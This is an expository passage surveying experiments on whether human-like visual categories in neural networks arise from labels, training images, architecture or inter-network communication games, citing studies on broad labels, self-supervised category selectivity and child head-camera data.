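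An experimenter can separate the effects of data, labels and task by training networks that differ in only one of them. If a human-like category disappears when the labels are removed, the labels mattered, at least for that network design and those photographs. The experiment can't show the effect of anything all the networks share. For example, if they all learn from pictures taken by people, it can't show how the photographers influenced the categories.

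### Broad and narrow labels

ImageNet's labels are an odd choice for training a network to see as people do. They include 120 breeds of dog, but *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* points out that no label groups the breeds together as dogs. Children commonly hear both specific names, such as those of breeds, and general ones, such as "dog".

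In *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021) trained four networks of the same design on the same photographs but with different labels. The photographs showed 30 basic-level categories, such as bananas and vans, from ten broader categories, such as fruit and vehicles. One network learned only the basic-level labels, another learned only the broader ones, and two learned both sets in opposite orders.

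The network trained only on broad names learned the same label, "mammal", for lions, gazelles and orangutans. Yet its representations separated the 30 basic kinds about as clearly as those of the network that had learned their names. A linear classifier trained on its representations to give the basic names got 80% of new photographs right, compared with 87% for the network trained on basic names. The network had therefore learned most of the finer distinctions without labels for them. This fits the searches of CIFAR-100, in which visual similarity came closer to forcing the narrow human classes than the broad ones. It was a fairly easy case, though, because the researchers had picked kinds that look quite different from one another, rather than harder ones such as lions and tigers.

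Broad names also made the network's odd-one-out choices slightly more like people's. When the three objects came from three different broad categories, the network trained only on broad names predicted 63% of people's choices, and the one trained only on basic names predicted 59%. In a comparison with brain scans of three people, however, the network that learned broad names first and basic names second matched best, with an average correlation of 0.54, followed by basic names alone at 0.50 and broad names alone at 0.42. The difference between 0.54 and 0.50 was not significant.

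A much larger experiment, reported in Mehta and Bonner's *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), found that broad labels can be enough for a network to learn human-aligned representations. To vary only the number of classes, Mehta and Bonner took a trained network's representations of the ImageNet photographs and split the photographs at the median along the direction in which the representations varied most. This gave two classes. Splitting along the direction with the next most variation gave four, and a third split gave eight, so *n* splits give 2ⁿ classes. A label for one of eight classes carries at most 3 bits of information, compared with about 10 for one of 1,000.

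Mehta and Bonner then trained networks from scratch to predict these labels, using between 2 and 64 classes. With as few as eight classes, the networks matched monkey and human visual cortex as well as or better than an otherwise identical network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They also agreed much better with human judgements about the THINGS objects. The eight-class network was closer to human judgements than the 1,000-class network for 82% of the objects, and it agreed with them more overall than CLIP or DINOv3 did. Networks trained on broad labels matched human judgements better than the 1,000-class network even with about 1% as many photographs. Three newer network designs showed the same pattern.

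This doesn't show that eight categories are enough for human vision. The comparison used the similarities between all pairs of objects, and most pairs contain very different things, such as a gorilla and an engine. So a network can score well by keeping animals, food and vehicles apart, even if it is poor at telling one bird from another. Mehta and Bonner accept that recognising things in detail requires more learning than a few broad distinctions can provide.

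Ahn's result for the brain seems to conflict with Mehta and Bonner's, since broad names alone gave the worst match in Ahn's study. But Ahn's team compared broad names with basic names instead of ImageNet's very narrow ones. They also used small networks, three people and 60 pictures, while Mehta and Bonner had scans of eight people and used 907 pictures for the final comparison.

As in the searches for categories, human knowledge can enter through the trained networks that supply the representations, which here included CLIP and AlexNet. A new network may receive only three bits for each photograph, but the choice of those bits can draw on a lot of that knowledge. Splits based on DINOv3, which learned without labels, gave similar results, so captions and labels do not fully explain the findings. Mehta and Bonner also defined eight classes by hand using three distinctions: natural or artificial,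 small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A network trained on these classes matched the human brain about as well as the 1,000-class network did, and agreed better with human judgements.

Networks trained on these different sets of labels developed fairly human similarity structures, which is some evidence that the similarity structure is closer to being forced than any particular set of classes is. But the choice of labels still matters. When Mehta and Bonner made the splits from raw pixels, so that the classes followed brightness and colour, the trained networks matched the visual cortex less well than an untrained network did.

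Ahn's team also trained a network on broad classes that were random mixtures of basic kinds. Class A, for example, might contain flutes, lemons and lions. The network then learned the 30 basic names. It sometimes did as well as the network that had started with real broad names, both at recognising distorted pictures and at matching the brain.

The two controls probably differed because the mixed classes still depended on what each picture showed. A network has to recognise flutes, lemons and lions to learn that they go together, but it can sort pictures by brightness without recognising anything. The second stage of training, with real names, must also have helped. Atanov's five-against-five groupings of CIFAR-10 were learnable for much the same reason, since they also depended on what each picture showed.

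Labels can still make a network's similarities more or less like the brain's. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* describes further training that gave one ImageNet network a bias towards animals and another a bias towards objects. In the front part of the ventral temporal cortex, an area of high-level vision, the correlation with brain data was 0.18 for the network with the animal bias, 0.11 for the one with the object bias and 0.08 for the original network. All three are low, but their order suggests that human brains give animals more importance than ordinary ImageNet training does.

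All these experiments isolate the effect of labels, but the labels either came from people or followed the main differences in an already trained representation. A stricter test would use learnable labellings that mean nothing to people, such as those from *Task Discovery*. If networks trained on those also came to represent lizards as similar to dogs, that similarity would come mostly from the images. Otherwise, human-like similarities would depend on learning roughly what people learn. Another useful test would mix ImageNet's classes at random into eight groups and skip the second stage of training.

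### Architecture, objective and images

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, asked which differences between networks affect how well they predict activity in human visual cortex. They selected 224 networks and compared groups that differed in one respect, holding other factors constant. Dartmouth's *fMRI brown bag* (2022), an announcement of a talk about an earlier stage of the work, calls these comparisons "opportunistic experiments", since they use networks that other people have already trained. These comparisons are less controlled than Ahn's or Mehta's experiments but can cover many more designs.

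Networks with very different architectures predicted brain activity almost equally well, as did networks trained on images alone and networks trained to match images with text. The choice of training photographs had the largest and most consistent effect. This suggests that a network's inductive bias matters less than the images it is trained on, roughly as one would expect if the categories came from the images.

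Conwell et al. (2021), in *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models*, found that the task clearly mattered, and that networks trained to categorise and self-supervised networks predicted the brain relatively well. The Taskonomy encoders also differed by task. Learning from images alone and learning to match them with text are fairly similar tasks in this respect, because both require a network to tell pictures apart by what they show, whereas removing noise from a photograph does not.

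The method may also have hidden some effects. Conwell and colleagues found that many networks predicted brain data similarly well even though their representations clearly differed, and they suggest that the standard methods are too flexible. When researchers can weight a network's units to fit the brain data, two quite different networks can make much the same predictions.

*Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla, 2025) gives an example of this problem. People have separate visual pathways for recognising objects, guiding actions, and seeing motion and social interactions. By the usual measures, the same networks match all three pathways well. Marvi's team broke down the responses of brains and networks into 20 components each, such as one that responds mainly to food. They checked whether the pairs of pictures that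 most strongly activated the same component in the brain also did so in the network. On this stricter measure, the networks resembled the recognition pathway much more than the other two.

A measure that gives nearly the same result for recognising a cup and reaching for it might also fail to detect a difference between architectures. Conwell's comparisons would be more convincing if they gave the same result on a stricter measure and used networks trained for the purpose, with only one of the architecture, the objective or the photographs changed each time.

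### Categories that emerge without labels

Some areas of the human visual cortex specialise in faces, bodies, scenes or written words, perhaps because each has its own innate mechanism or its own task. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) tested whether a network could develop similar specialisation without either. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet's photographs without the labels, using a self-supervised method that keeps the representations of different photographs distinct.

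The researchers then looked for specialised units the way neuroscientists look for specialised brain areas. They showed the network pictures of faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects, and picked out units that responded significantly more to one of the first four kinds. In one late layer, 35.7% of the units qualified. In an untrained network 14.6% did, but their selectivity was weaker and, unlike the trained network's, didn't hold up with a second set of pictures. This suggests that the trained network had learned its selectivity from the photographs.

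The specialised units also had different functions. Prince's team added a classifier to name the ImageNet categories, then switched off one group of units at a time. Switching off the face units impaired recognition of different categories from those affected by switching off the scene units. For each pair of groups, the team compared the damage across the 1,000 categories, and the average correlation was only 0.02.

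Pictures of similar things tend to share visual features, so a network trained to distinguish over a million individual pictures will still place similar ones near each other. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* makes the same argument about categories in general. Such a network can group faces together without face labels if faces look enough like one another and unlike everything else.

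Janini and Cichy (2026) ran a more detailed test in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*. They identified face and scene units in eight self-supervised networks and compared them with the face and scene areas of 32 people. The pictures covered 40 conditions, including round and angular chairs, cartoon faces, animals, and big and small objects. Across conditions, the average response of the scene units correlated at 0.93 with that of the human scene area, and the average response of the face units correlated at 0.73 with that of the human face area. Without the pictures of scenes and faces, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.59. For example, the face units and face areas both preferred round objects, and the scene units and scene areas both preferred angular objects.

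This is good evidence that neither labels nor inborn face machinery is necessary for a face category. It also fits the finding that monkeys raised without seeing faces lacked normal face patches. But brains and networks resemble each other less beyond the well-known categories. *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex* ranked a broad range of categories by how selectively brains and networks respond to them, and found only moderate agreement. A few dimensions, mostly about meaning, explained the brain's ranking, while explaining the networks' rankings took more dimensions, mostly about appearance.

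Prince and colleagues stress that what a network learns depends on its training images. Their general network developed few units for bodies, and they suggest this may be because ImageNet doesn't show enough poses and social interactions. They also trained a network only to tell 3,372 people's faces apart. It predicted one of the brain's face areas less well than the general network's face units did, with a correlation of 0.32 against 0.58. This suggests that training on images of other things helps to shape a brain-like response to faces. But the two networks were trained on different photographs, and only the face network learned from labels, so either difference couldLexplain the result. It would be fairer to train the face network without labels, or to train the general network on its original photographs with all the faces blurred.

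### Photographs that people framed

Even without labels, ImageNet reflects the choices of the people who took and selected its photographs. Photographers tend to centre things they already have names for, so a self-supervised network may recover those choices.

The training method makes this worse. Two crops from a close-up of a dog will probably both show parts of the dog, so a network that learns to represent them alike also learns that ears and paws belong together. Two crops from a picture of a street might show a bicycle and a window. A network trained the same way on pictures like that would tend to group things by where they occur.

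Cameras on children's heads avoid some of this selection. The best-known recordings, SAYCam, come from cameras that three young children wore for a few hours a week. In a 2024 paper, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks without labels on about 200 hours of one child's recordings. The best of these networks averaged about 70% of the performance of a strong ImageNet-trained network on recognition and related tasks. The networks learned some broad categories and could often locate objects, but their representations focused less on objects than those of networks trained on all of ImageNet. Recordings from the other two children gave similar results.

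So a network can learn much of the human sorting from pictures that nobody composed. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from framing, because the recordings also contain far fewer places and objects than ImageNet. The tests also used labelled examples of human categories, so they don't show which categories the network would have formed without them.

Also in 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues added language by training a network on 61 hours of one child's recordings, together with transcripts of what adults said to the child. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This shows that a network can learn to connect many words with visible things from a child's experience, without inborn knowledge of the categories. Because the training included words, the study doesn't show how the child would have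 categorized things without them.

Recordings from a camera on a child's head also reflect human preferences. Children turn towards what interests them, adults hold things up for them to see, and most of the objects in a home exist because people wanted them. These recordings reduce the influence of photographers but keep that of a human body and household. An abstract in the Vision Sciences Society's *Object Recognition* describes another approach, a rendering engine that generates training pictures to the researchers' specifications. This gives researchers full control over the framing, but someone still has to decide which objects to build.

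Even the camera-trap study relied on DINOv3, which had already learned from photographs on the web. A better experiment would train a network from scratch on footage from unattended cameras, or from cameras carried by another species, in a place with few human artefacts. Researchers could then search its representations for categories without specifying how many to find. If dogs, birds and trees still formed separate groups, the choices of human photographers would be an unlikely explanation. Artefact categories are harder to test, partly because a network can only learn them from places where people have put the objects, so this one would be unlikely to learn a category for chairs.

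### Networks that invent words for images

Communication is the remaining source of constraint. Researchers can isolate it with guessing games like the one for colours, but with photographs. One network sees two pictures and sends the other network a symbol for one of them. The symbols start with no meaning and acquire whatever meanings help the pair win.

Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni examined such a game in 2018. Networks that communicated well developed representations that matched each other almost perfectly but did not capture what kinds of things the pictures showed. Networks trained on photographs could still play the game when the researchers replaced the pictures with random noise. The networks had apparently learned to compare two pictures without recognising anything in either.

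This counts against the idea that the need to communicate forces human-like categories. It doesn't show that human words are arbitrary, because the networks' symbols only had to pick out one of two pictures, not help anyone find food or predict what an animal will do. The colour-naming networks developed much more human-like systems, but they received colours in coordinates based on human vision. What networks communicate about and how that input is encoded seem to matter more than the fact that they communicate.

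For the same reason, it matters how the networks' vision was trained. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* used networks whose vision had been pretrained on classification. If such networks develop human-like words, the labels from that earlier training may be the cause.

The same problem affects *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which introduces CATS Net. This network stores each category as a list of 20 numbers called a concept vector. One part of the network uses the vector to control how strongly another part responds to each visual feature. That second part then outputs "yes" or "no" for whether a photograph shows the category. Replacing the apple vector with the chair vector turns the same network from an apple detector into a chair detector.

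A concept vector can also be transferred from one network to another. Guo's team trained 100 pairs of networks on CIFAR-100. In each pair, the teacher learned all 100 categories, and the student learned all but one. Another small network learned to translate the teacher's vectors into the student's. When given the translated vector for its missing category, the student answered correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The transfer could work only if the two networks had arranged their concepts in partly similar ways, and the correlation between their arrangements was 0.35.

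Human arrangements of concepts also worked. Another test used vectors derived from how people use words in text. Given the vector for a word that had played no part in its training, a network recognised the matching pictures 75% of the time. With vectors based on human odd-one-out choices, the figure was 70%. The position of a new concept among familiar ones therefore gives some information about what it looks like.

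However, a network doesn't need a sensible arrangement of concepts just to recognise categories it has trained on. On ImageNet, fixed random vectors were only about two percentage points less accurate than vectors the network had learned, and vectors based on human word use were slightly worse than the random ones. When the researchers shrank both parts of the network from three layers to one, random vectors gave 79% accuracy and learned ones gave 95%. As accounts based on efficiency would predict, a network with spare capacity can apparently work with almost any arrangement of its concepts, while a smaller one benefits from an arrangement that suits the pictures.

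People supplied the 100 categories for CATS Net, and a network already trained on ImageNet supplied the visual features for both teacher and student, which may explain some of the agreement between them. The experiment tests how networks arrange and share categories that they have been given. Testing whether communication leads to particular categories would require both networks to learn their visual features from unlabelled pictures, with the number of words and their uses developing during training instead of being set in advance. The networks would also need several tasks that depend on the words, such as finding things, avoiding them and predicting what they will do next, so that a trick that works on random noise would not be enough.
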